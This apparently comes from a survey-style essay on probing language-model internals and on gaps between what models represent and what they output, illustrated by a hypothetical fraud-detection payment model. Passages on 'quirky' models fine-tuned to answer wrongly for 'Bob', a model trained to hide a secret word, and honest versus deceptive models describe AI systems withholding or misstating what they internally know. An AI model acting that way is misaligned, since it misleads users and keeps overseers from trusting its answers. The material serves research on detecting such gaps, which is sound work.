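The result also depends on the transfer. If $u=0$, the probability of approval is 0.475 with the mark at +1 and 0.525 with it at −1, so the mark determines whether approval is more likely than not. This is true whenever $u$ is between −0.05 and 0.05. Engineers who tested only customers in good standing would miss this effect, and an average over all transfers could hide it if borderline customers were rare.

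### Misleading results and how to check for them

A probe can compute the answer itself. Without its third component, Stalnaker's machine never computes whether the sum of its two numbers is even. If it marks even numbers +1 and odd numbers −1, the sum is even exactly when the product of the two marks is +1. A linear probe cannot multiply its inputs, so it would fail to find the answer. A more flexible probe could learn to multiply and classify every sum correctly, and an engineer might credit the machine with an answer that only the probe had computed. When applied to a language model, a flexible probe may instead memorise which words go with which label. Researchers usually check for this with a control task, in which they give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. The probe can succeed at this task only by memorising, so if it does well, success with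 the real labels is poor evidence about the model.

A probe may also pick up something that tends to accompany fraud. If most of the fraudulent transfers in the training set came from new accounts, a probe for account age would look like a probe for fraud. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recall finding this sort of problem in probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to tell true statements from false ones. The original training data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had been trained on some other negations.

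The bank's engineers could check for this by testing the probe on honest transfers from new accounts and fraudulent ones from old accounts. They could also train a second classifier on only the text of the transfer and compare it with the probe. *Conditional probing* (2021) turns this comparison into a measure of how much usable information a representation adds to a baseline.

Interventions have a similar weakness, because removing the fraud direction may also remove some of the information about account age. Harding therefore requires an intervention to leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. One way to judge how much change in those predictions is acceptable is to compare it with the change caused by a random intervention of the same size.

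Much of what a probe reads may have no effect on the model's output, even when the probe's direction as a whole does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while instructing the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split the model's activations into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings.

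Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes were not a sign that the intervention had simply broken it. The contrast was weaker when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing the shared features changed 12.2 per cent of the answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent.

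An intervention can also appear to do nothing because another component takes over. In the best-known case, a language model had to work out which of two named people receives something. When researchers disabled the attention heads that copy the right name to the output, a backup head copied it instead. If the payment model had a backup for its fraud mark, the engineers could delete the mark in one place, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the model did not use it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes checking for backups by disabling the main route first and then testing which other components have become important.

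*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair comes from counterweights, which are heads that oppose other heads even in the intact model. It identifies seven of them in the same naming task. Suppose head A adds 5 to the score for "block", and head B reads A's output and subtracts 4. Deleting A also removes B's subtraction, so the score falls by only 1. That drop is A's full net effect, whereas if B were a backup, deleting A would hide how much A normally contributes.

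Finally, an intervention can put the model in a state that it never meets in ordinary use. The steering in the table clearly did this, but patching can do it even when each copied value is ordinary. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometrical example. If a model's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. The paper also reports that three common intervention methods all moved activations away from their natural range in practice.

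Changing a model's activations to test their effect can put the model in a state that does not occur naturally. This is harmless if the next computation ignores the difference. For example, adding a change $v$ to the input of a weight matrix $W$ does not affect the output if $Wv=0$. It is harmful when the unusual state activates a normally dormant pathway, because the output may then change as the researchers predicted but for a different reason. Researchers can guard against this by keeping their changes small and measuring how far the altered activations diverge from natural ones. Grant and colleagues also trained one intervention method with a penalty for divergence. In a model with seven billion parameters, this reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate, though they regard it as only a first step.

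### A model that always answered yes

Some apparent gaps between what a model has computed and what it answers come from a bias towards one answer rather than from hidden knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, could tell if a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The test used 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, which made 600 valid conclusions. Each had an invalid partner that differed by one edit, such as a negation or a swapped name. The model answered yes to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50 per cent.

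A signal's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one, so guessing scores 0.5. A linear probe on layer 18 scored 0.96 on logical structures it had not seen in training, while a measure of how many words the conclusion shared with the premises scored 0.76.

Part of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusions were on their own, since a probe still scored 0.82 when the model had not seen the premises. But when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped, the score was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, so the model had apparently compared those conclusions with the premises.

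The verdict also reached the model's output. Villuri and colleagues found that the margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, without any probe. The margin tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for every conclusion, valid or not, and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. When they fitted one new cut-off on 29 of the structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure, accuracy rose to 81 per cent.

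The same repair would work on the payment model if every customer had $u=1$. Fraudulent transfers would then have a logit of 1.9 and honest ones 2.1, so approving only transfers with a logit above 2 would separate them perfectly, even though the fraud mark has never changed a decision.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect on Qwen3-0.6B. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 82 per cent, while largely preserving the conclusions' ranking by margin. Villuri and colleagues then tried 90 combinations of wording and answer labels across five models. Accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

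Larger models held less information that their answers did not use. The version with four billion parameters answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly, and the probe's AUC was only 0.01 higher than the margin's. The version with eight billion answered only 85 per cent correctly, mainly because 113 of its answers contained neither "yes" nor "no". It scored 94 per cent when Villuri and colleagues made it choose between the two words.

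A cut-off cannot fix every failure. When the four-billion-parameter model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of words, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order.

Villuri and colleagues also built a spatial task, in which an ant starts at the centre of a grid and follows a list of moves, and the model judges whether it ends at a given position. Each false position was the true end of another ant's path, so the position alone did not reveal the answer, and a classifier that saw only the position scored 0.500. The small model again answered yes every time. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was little information about the answer to detect. With two or three moves, they scored 0.59 and 0.70. In these shorter tasks, the activations held some information about the answer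 that the output scores mostly lacked, and a new cut-off could not have recovered it.

Many earlier claims that models hold more information than their outputs show came from experiments in which a model writes an answer in its own words and a probe predicts whether the answer is correct. When Villuri and colleagues ran such an experiment, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. With keyword-based labels, the features scored 0.87 and the probe 0.86. With more careful labels, on the four-billion-parameter model, the features scored about 0.95 and the probe about 0.82. The models' wrong answers were often fragments, which a reader could recognize from the text. A probe in such an experiment may still detect information that the text doesn't reveal, but its accuracy alone can't show that it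 does.

The models were small, the tasks were artificial, and Villuri and colleagues did not intervene on the activations. The margin determines whether the answer is "yes" or "no", but nobody has shown that the margin depends on the direction the probe reads.

### Probes against stated classifications

Choo and colleagues compared how accurately probes and the models themselves classify requests by three criteria: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes anything, as a booking does. They trained the probes on 1,600 requests, using the activations just before the model begins its answer, and tested them on 920 others. Across four models with between seven and nine billion parameters, the probes got all three labels right for 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of requests. When asked to classify the requests, with definitions of the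 criteria and four examples in the prompt, the models got all three right for 54 to 69 per cent.

Classifiers that used only the text of the requests, with no access to the models, scored 83 to 86 per cent, which also beat every model's stated classification. The classifiers had 1,600 labelled examples and the models were given only four, so much of the gap may come from that difference rather than from information that the models fail to report.

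The better evidence comes from 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The request already contains the answer, but the title suggests that the model must check live stock. The probes got all three labels right for 58 to 62 per cent of these requests, compared with 36 to 39 per cent for the text classifiers. So the activations probably hold information that simple text classifiers miss. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information to choose a tool. Other researchers have studied that question in tool use and in games.

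### When information counts as a representation

On some philosophical theories, a successful probe would be enough to show that a model represents something. These theories hold that representing the world just means carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if this is right, language models face no special barrier to representing the world. The payment model would then represent fraud even if the mark never affected anything.

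Harding sets a stricter standard, under which a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. To test for use, researchers reduce the information about the property while keeping other information roughly the same. They have to reduce what can be extracted by every probe that might plausibly resemble the way later layers read the activation, because a method that removes only what linear probes can extract may leave information that a nonlinear computation can still use. If the output then gets worse by the task's own measure, the system was using the information.

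Whether removing information makes a model's output worse can depend on how the output is measured. In the payment example, removing $s$ from a fraudulent transfer with $u=1$ lowers the probability of blocking it from 13.0 to 11.9 per cent. This is slightly worse if the bank scores the probabilities, but no worse if it counts only decisions. Harding accepts that representation comes in degrees, and thinks the threshold should depend on what we want to explain.

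To test for misrepresentation, researchers correct the activation and see whether the output improves. Suppose BERT, an earlier language model, rates "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and researchers suspect that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. They shift the activation towards "noun" without changing the rest of it. If BERT now rates the sentence as more grammatical, the suspicion was right. Patching in an activation from another sentence is a less direct test, because the model may have misrepresented that sentence too.

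*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that task-specific criteria are better suited to engineering than to a general theory of representation. It also rejects the requirement about misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. In the payment model, for example, if $s$ is wrongly −1 for a fraudulent transfer with $u=1$, the model approves the transfer, but it would also have approved it with the correct mark.

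### When a representation counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set standards for something more specific, an internal representation of truth that deserves the name of belief. A model would have one if it marked sentences as true or false, or gave them some level of confidence, and used those marks to decide what to output. They propose four standards, each a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right about matters on which we should expect the model to be right.
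- **Coherence:** it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way that suits a belief, when producing its output.

Accuracy, coherence and uniformity cannot replace a test of whether the model uses the information. A probe could be accurate and fairly coherent even if it detected whether a statement is both true and widely believed by Westerners, because that property would match the truth on most test sentences. Uniformity is required partly for practical reasons, since people could not easily read a model that stored truth differently for every subject. Some evidence also suggests that models are not fully uniform. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

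Herrmann and Levinstein think it is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses grammatical information. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than with "are". Changing a belief has no single expected effect on the output, because the output also depends on the model's goal. True beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would give different answers.

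In one clear example, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. When researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it recommends a newspaper instead. This change makes sense for an adviser who no longer believes umbrellas help keep people dry. If a stronger fraud mark made the payment model more willing to approve a transfer, the mark would also affect the output. But in a system that otherwise works to stop fraud, it would be a poor candidate for the belief that the transfer is fraudulent.

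Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that even if language models have degrees of confidence, the usual ways of measuring them may not track the truth. One of these methods treats the probability that a model gives to an answer as its confidence in that answer. This method would imply that Qwen3-0.6B leaned towards accepting all 600 invalid conclusions. But the margins that Villuri and colleagues measured suggest that the probabilities reflected both the model's assessment of each conclusion and a general lean towards "yes".

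### A test of belief-guided agency

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tried to show that internal representations guide a model's choices as beliefs would. This is one item on a list of possible indicators of consciousness, though they stress that passing the test would not prove a model conscious. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with two competing answers. For example, they told the models that George Auriol worked in London, when he actually worked in Paris, and asked where he worked. The models reasoned in writing before giving a final answer.

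To measure how strongly each answer figured in the model's activations, they copied each activation into a separate run on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", where it replaced the activation for "x". They repeated this at several layers. If any of the resulting texts mentioned Paris, the activation scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise it scored 0. The average over all positions $i$ and layers $\ell$ of the written reasoning $g$ is what they call belief dominance:

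$$BD(g,b)=\frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i\sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell,b)$$

Here $b$ is the answer, $L$ is the number of layers and $\psi$ is the score of 0 or 1. With no misleading claim in the prompt, the median difference between the right answer's dominance and the wrong answer's (right minus wrong) was 0.45 for Gemma and 0.61 for Llama. When the prompt asserted the wrong answer, the median fell to −0.35 for Gemma and 0.21 for Llama. Mentioning the wrong answer in a neutral sentence had a much smaller effect. The models also tended to choose whichever answer was dominant.

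To test whether dominance affected the choice, they steered. They took an activation $h'$ that encoded the answer the model had not chosen, and added it at intervals while the model was reasoning:

$$h\leftarrow (h+\alpha h')\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h+\alpha h'\rVert}$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength, and the fraction keeps the activation at its original length, which prevents one kind of abnormal state. The researchers stopped before the final answer. The gap between the scores for the two answers moved in the expected direction in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance, depending on the model, the task and the answer they amplified.

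This is evidence of use, but the measure of success is lenient because it counts any shift in the right direction, even if the model's answer stays the same. By that measure, flipping the fraud mark in the payment model would succeed every time, although at $u=1$ it never changes a decision. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also use "belief" for a representation of Paris, not of the claim that Auriol worked there. A model that spends several sentences rejecting Paris would also have Paris represented in its activations. Averaging over all the reasoning reduces this problem, but it does not test the coherence that Herrmann and Levinstein ask for.

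The last experiment tested whether the models could monitor these states. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues showed each model 30 questions, each labelled from 1 to 3 for how dominant an answer had been in the model's own activations. Without explaining the labels, they then asked the model to label new questions. On factual questions the models were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. On puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma did somewhat better than chance and Llama did not.

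They then injected an activation for the wrong answer into Gemma without changing the text of the question. With the injection, Gemma labelled 47 per cent of factual questions as high for that answer, up from 17 per cent, so the labels depended on the activations and not only on the wording. But injecting a wrong answer such as "London" may have much the same effect as making London more prominent in the question. Gemma could have learned to give high labels to questions in which the wrong answer stands out, without monitoring anything that deserves to be called a belief.

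## Facts retrieved too late, only from some cues, or overwritten

Suppose a customer of the bank sends money to "the director of Larkfield Ltd". The payment model's weights hold the facts that a man called Dunn runs Larkfield and that he has a conviction for fraud. To block the transfer, the model has to connect the company to Dunn and then Dunn to the conviction. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Dunn the bridge entity. Language models often get such questions wrong even when they can answer each half separately.

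### Two lookups in one pass

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how models complete phrases such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono, without writing anything in between. They built 82,020 of these queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters.

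A model might answer "Yoko Ono" by a shortcut, because her name often appears with "Imagine". Biran and colleagues therefore dropped any query that a model could still answer from "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They counted a failure only if the model could name the performer of "Imagine" and the spouse of John Lennon when asked separately, so it must have had both facts.

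To find out where each answer formed, they had a separate run of the model describe the activations, much as Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues later did. This method found the bridge entity at the end of phrases like "the performer of Imagine" in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, usually in the early layers. The final answer tended to appear later, at the last word of the query. In the 32-layer version of LLaMA 3, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and around layer 12 when it failed.

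A transformer goes through its layers only once per word. If only the first twelve layers can look up Lennon's wife, and Lennon's name doesn't reach the last word until layer 15, the model can't use those layers to look her up.

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by feeding late activations to earlier layers, a method they call back-patching. They ran a query that the model had got wrong and saved the activation at one word in a later layer, say layer 20. They then reran the query with that activation inserted at the same word in an earlier layer, say layer 8, so that the layers in between processed it a second time. The activation came from the model's own run on the same query, so it added no outside information. For 32 to 66 per cent of the failed queries, depending on the model and the word, at least one such insertion produced the right answer.

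That measure is easy to satisfy, because a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and success with any one pair was enough. Also, in two of the six models, the bridge entity formed slightly earlier on average in the failures than in the successes. Lateness is probably one of several causes of the failures.

In 33 to 65 per cent of the failures, Biran and colleagues could also read the correct final answer from the activations at the last word. But their method inserts the activation into another run of the model, sometimes at an early layer, and that run may have done the second lookup itself, just as a flexible probe can compute an answer that the model never did. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had originally retrieved Yoko Ono's name and then failed to output it.

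### Why writing down the first answer helps

If a model can write before it answers, it can begin with "The performer is John Lennon". Lennon's name then becomes part of the model's input and passes through every layer, starting with the first. Biran and colleagues expected written reasoning to work far better than back-patching for getting correct answers.

Starting again from the first layer may matter for a reason other than order. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, or trained them further, on a small set of new texts containing invented facts. The models learned, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and they could answer questions about either fact. They could usually also say where Russ's spouse was born when allowed to reason in writing, but without written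 reasoning they did no better than chance.

If layer order were the only obstacle, the models should have got about half the questions right, because facts scattered at random across the layers would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order on Llama 3 8B by training only its earlier layers on the marriages and only later ones on the birthplaces, but it still failed. They suspect that a model learns to represent Hay in one form when her name is an answer and in another when it starts a lookup. Writing the name would convert the first form into the second.

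Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar mismatch in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model saw every fact on its own during training, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions. It later answered new two-hop questions correctly if the second fact had appeared in such questions during training, and failed if that fact had only appeared alone. The lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly even when the model failed.

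Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the model learns single facts. The lower layers already retrieve the answer, so the upper layers only have to turn it into an output word and are not trained to retrieve Ono from Lennon. When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so that the model in effect ran the same layers twice, it could answer all the kinds of two-hop question in the test.

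### How newer models do

Models have become much better at answering two-hop questions without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a forum post, tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (he died at 86, so the answer is radon). GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent. Gemini also got 34 per cent of three-hop questions right, but no model did much better than chance with four hops. The post notes a small possibility that Gemini used hidden reasoning in some tests.

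Opus and Gemini did this well only when the prompt included filler, which was the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini's two-hop score fell to 46 per cent. The filler gave the models more positions but no more layers. A fact found in layer 30 at one position cannot reach layer 10 at the next, so the benefit probably comes from running more lookups in parallel.

Size alone doesn't guarantee the skill. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on as many as a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three others were each born in the same year as someone else, and asked for a birth year. No model reliably beat the one-in-three accuracy of guessing. The prompt contained all the necessary facts, so facts stored in the wrong layers of the models cannot explain the result.

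Models may not work through longer questions step by step. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with up to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 had answered correctly. On four-hop questions, the final answer first became readable in Llama 3 around layer 4 on average, before the first bridge entity, which became readable between layers 5 and 6. Liu and colleagues think that early layers recall many associated facts at once and later attention heads select among them. They saw no such reversal on two-hop questions, so their finding doesn't count against Biran and colleagues' account of those.

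If the payment model fails in this way over Larkfield, it has both facts about Dunn but, like Schwarz's chess player, never concludes that the money is going to a fraudster. An engineer might find Dunn's name in the activations, but there would be no fraud mark there. The model would not have known that the transfer was going to a fraudster, even though it knew the facts that imply this. A standard that forbids only catastrophes caused knowingly would therefore excuse the approval, even if the bank could have prevented it by letting the model write one more sentence.

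### Facts that only some cues retrieve

Language models can retrieve a fact in one direction and fail in the other, like Elga and Rayo's Jack with his neighbour's name and apartment number. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities. Some texts gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

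They then gave the model descriptions and asked for the names. The model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when the training texts had put the description first, but never when they had put the name first. In the second case, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the same set, so there was no sign of a weak memory that a better question might have brought out.

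The effect was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of a celebrity 79 per cent of the time, but given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This comparison is less controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order had appeared in the training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid some questions about private people. When the prompt contained the fact in one order, GPT-4 could easily reverse it.

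*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes some of the effect to the training objective. When a text puts Daphne Barrington's name before her film, a model that learns by predicting the next word practises getting from the name to the film, but not the reverse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies models that learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, which suffer less from the problem. It also warns against testing whether a model will swap the two names in a sentence, because the swapped sentence doesn't always follow from the original and producing it is then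 a mistake.

By 2026, the gap had narrowed but not closed. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To find out whether a model had stored a fact at all, they gave it the original passage up to the missing detail and asked it to continue, or to answer a question about the detail. To find out whether it knew the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. Let $g(q)$ be the share of a model's gradable answers to question $q$ that were right, $E_f$ the tasks that supply the passage for fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the four questions. Then

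$$\text{encoded: }\ \exists q\in E_f,\ g(q)>0.5\qquad\qquad \text{known: }\ \forall q\in Q_f,\ g(q)>0.5$$

A model encodes a fact if it succeeds on at least one task, and knows it only if it succeeds on all four questions. This definition of encoding resembles Lewis's one-compartment rule for knowledge, and the definition of knowing is stricter than Elga and Rayo's test for belief.

Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, yet they couldn't recall 25 to 33 per cent of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the models had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list.

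Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the reversed facts but fail to recall them. The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a list that includes Oasis gives the model the cue it needs to retrieve the Boardwalk. The model can then check each option in the direction it learned. Written reasoning may help in the same way, by producing the names of candidate bands.

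Unlike the Larkfield failure, this is a case of blocked access. If the payment model recognises a fraudster from an account number but not from a name, the fact is in its weights but isn't retrieved when it sees only the name. Whether the model knows about the conviction therefore depends on which cue it gets, and for the approval, what matters is what it could retrieve from the name. An investigator who later types in the account number and gets a confident "yes, he has a conviction" could easily overestimate what the model had retrieved when it approved the payment.

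### A model trained to be wrong for Bob

In other failures, the correct answer does form during the run. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a specific kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". They used eight base models and 12 sets of questions. In the addition set, the model judged whether sums were correct, and for Bob it accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. It would call "24 + 31 = 65" true for Bob and false for Alice.

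They trained linear probes to separate true from false statements in Alice's prompts, then applied the same probes to Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still tracked the truth when the model gave Bob's wrong answers. In later layers, they sometimes matched the model's output instead.

The best kind of probe recovered 89 per cent of a gap in AUC. This figure is easily mistaken for accuracy. Mallen and colleagues calculated it as

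$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{AUC}-\text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The ceiling was an average AUC of 0.89, from a last-layer probe trained on correct labels and scored on how well it tracked the truth in Alice's prompts. The floor was 0.53, from a last-layer probe trained on Bob's answers and scored on how well it tracked the truth in Bob's prompts. Recovering 89 per cent of the distance between them means an AUC of about 0.85. When the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the best kind recovered 75 per cent.

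For Bob's sums, the model needs to work out the real total to recognise one whose first digit is too high. That need can't explain all the results. In another set, the model judged whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, and its rule for Bob was only to look for words such as "not" and "never". The best probe still recovered 98 per cent of the gap in that set.

"Overwritten" is slightly misleading for these answers, because the later layers changed the model's output without erasing the evidence for the correct answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained a new probe on correct labels in Bob's prompts, it detected the correct answer in the last layer almost as well as in Alice's prompts (AUCs of about 0.86 and 0.87).

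It is less clear whether the model used the information it held about truth. Mallen and colleagues flipped activations along the probes' directions and found relatively small effects on the output in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best. They suggest that the flips may have put the models in unnatural states. Also, the directions that affected the output most came not from the ordinary classifiers but from a simpler method, which takes the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

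Later researchers have tried methods other than such probes to extract information that a model withholds. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word but never state it. They recovered the word both from the model's activations and by prompting alone. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside a model to report what the first leaves out.

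### Late layers that copy mistakes

This can happen without anyone training a model to be wrong. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples with systematically swapped labels. In a simplified version, the prompt might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", then ask about beet. With enough examples, the models increasingly chose "sport" for vegetables.

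Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, to see what the model would have answered had it stopped there. For the first dozen or so layers of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the answers were about equally accurate whether the examples were right or wrong. Around layer 13 the accuracies diverged, and with wrong examples, later layers tended to make the answers worse. Across 14 real classification tasks, the full model got 37.4 per cent right after wrong examples, compared with 47.7 per cent when everything after layer 16 was switched off. The late layers helped slightly after correct examples, when the full model scored 65.5 per cent and the shortened one 64.0 per cent.

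They traced much of the damage to attention heads that copy labels from earlier examples of the same kind. Switching off five of these heads, about 1 per cent of the total, closed 38.9 per cent of the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples on average. The effect varied between models. Switching off the late layers of the larger GPT-NeoX raised its accuracy by less than a percentage point.

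This is better evidence of use than a probe could give. The logit lens reads an answer in the same form that the model's output step reads, and the interventions show that the model can output the correct answer once the copying heads no longer counteract it. If later components outweighed the payment model's fraud mark in this way, the conclusion would have been present in the run and able to affect the decision. That would be a stronger reason to say that the model knew than either the Larkfield case or a missing cue gives.

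It is still unclear what task the model was carrying out. Someone who has seen forty vegetables labelled "sport" might reasonably decide that the user wants beet labelled "sport" too, and answer that way while knowing what beet is. Halawi and colleagues describe the models as knowing the right answer and imitating the wrong one. Their experiments fit that description, but they fit equally well with a model that has correctly worked out an odd set of instructions. The difference would matter a great deal for a payment model. If a bank fills the prompt with past approvals of fraudulent transfers, the model may approve another because it has lost track of the fraud, or because it has inferred that the bank doesn't mind.

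## Information that can be read out but barely affects the choice

A signal can persist to the last layer, with nothing outweighing it, and still barely affect what the model does. The payment model's fraud mark has almost no effect when a customer is in good standing. Researchers have looked for real knowing-doing gaps of this kind, first in models' answers to questions and later in their tool use, game play and responses to harmful requests.

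### Recognising an answer and producing it

Some of the early evidence came from single attention heads. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They paired each question with true and false answers, ran the pairs through LLaMA 7B, and trained a separate probe on each head's output to classify the answers as true or false. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, on a head in layer 14, classified 83.3 per cent of the answers correctly. Li and colleagues report a gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the probes and the accuracy of the model's own answers.

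Those two figures come from tasks of different difficulty. The probe only has to accept or reject a supplied answer, so guessing scores 50 per cent, whereas the model has to come up with an answer itself. Egan's Lucille would show a similar gap, since she recognises "Gretl" but can't produce it.

Li and colleagues also intervened. They picked the heads with the most accurate probes and, while the model was writing, replaced each head's output $a$ with

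$$a' = a+\alpha\sigma\theta$$

where $\theta$ is a direction that separates true answers from false ones, $\sigma$ is how much the head's output normally varies along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. So these directions can affect whether an answer is true. But the shift is the same for every question, which makes it poor evidence that the model had worked out any particular answer. A model can also become more truthful by replying "I have no comment", and Li and colleagues found that they had to trade some helpfulness for truthfulness.

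Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the comparison fairer by measuring both sides in the same way. Take a question $q$, its correct answers $A$ and a set of plausible wrong answers $B$. A scoring method $S$ gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge according to $S$ is the share of pairs that $S$ ranks correctly:

$$K_q(S)=\frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,b)\right]$$

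External methods can use only the probabilities that a model gives to words, while internal methods can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method ranks answers clearly better than every external one.

One test question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW makes an engine called the B58. The list of answers had two correct entries, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability that Gemma 2 9B would write each answer was higher for the correct one in three of the pairs. The probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether an answer was correct ranked five pairs correctly, and a linear probe ranked all eight correctly.

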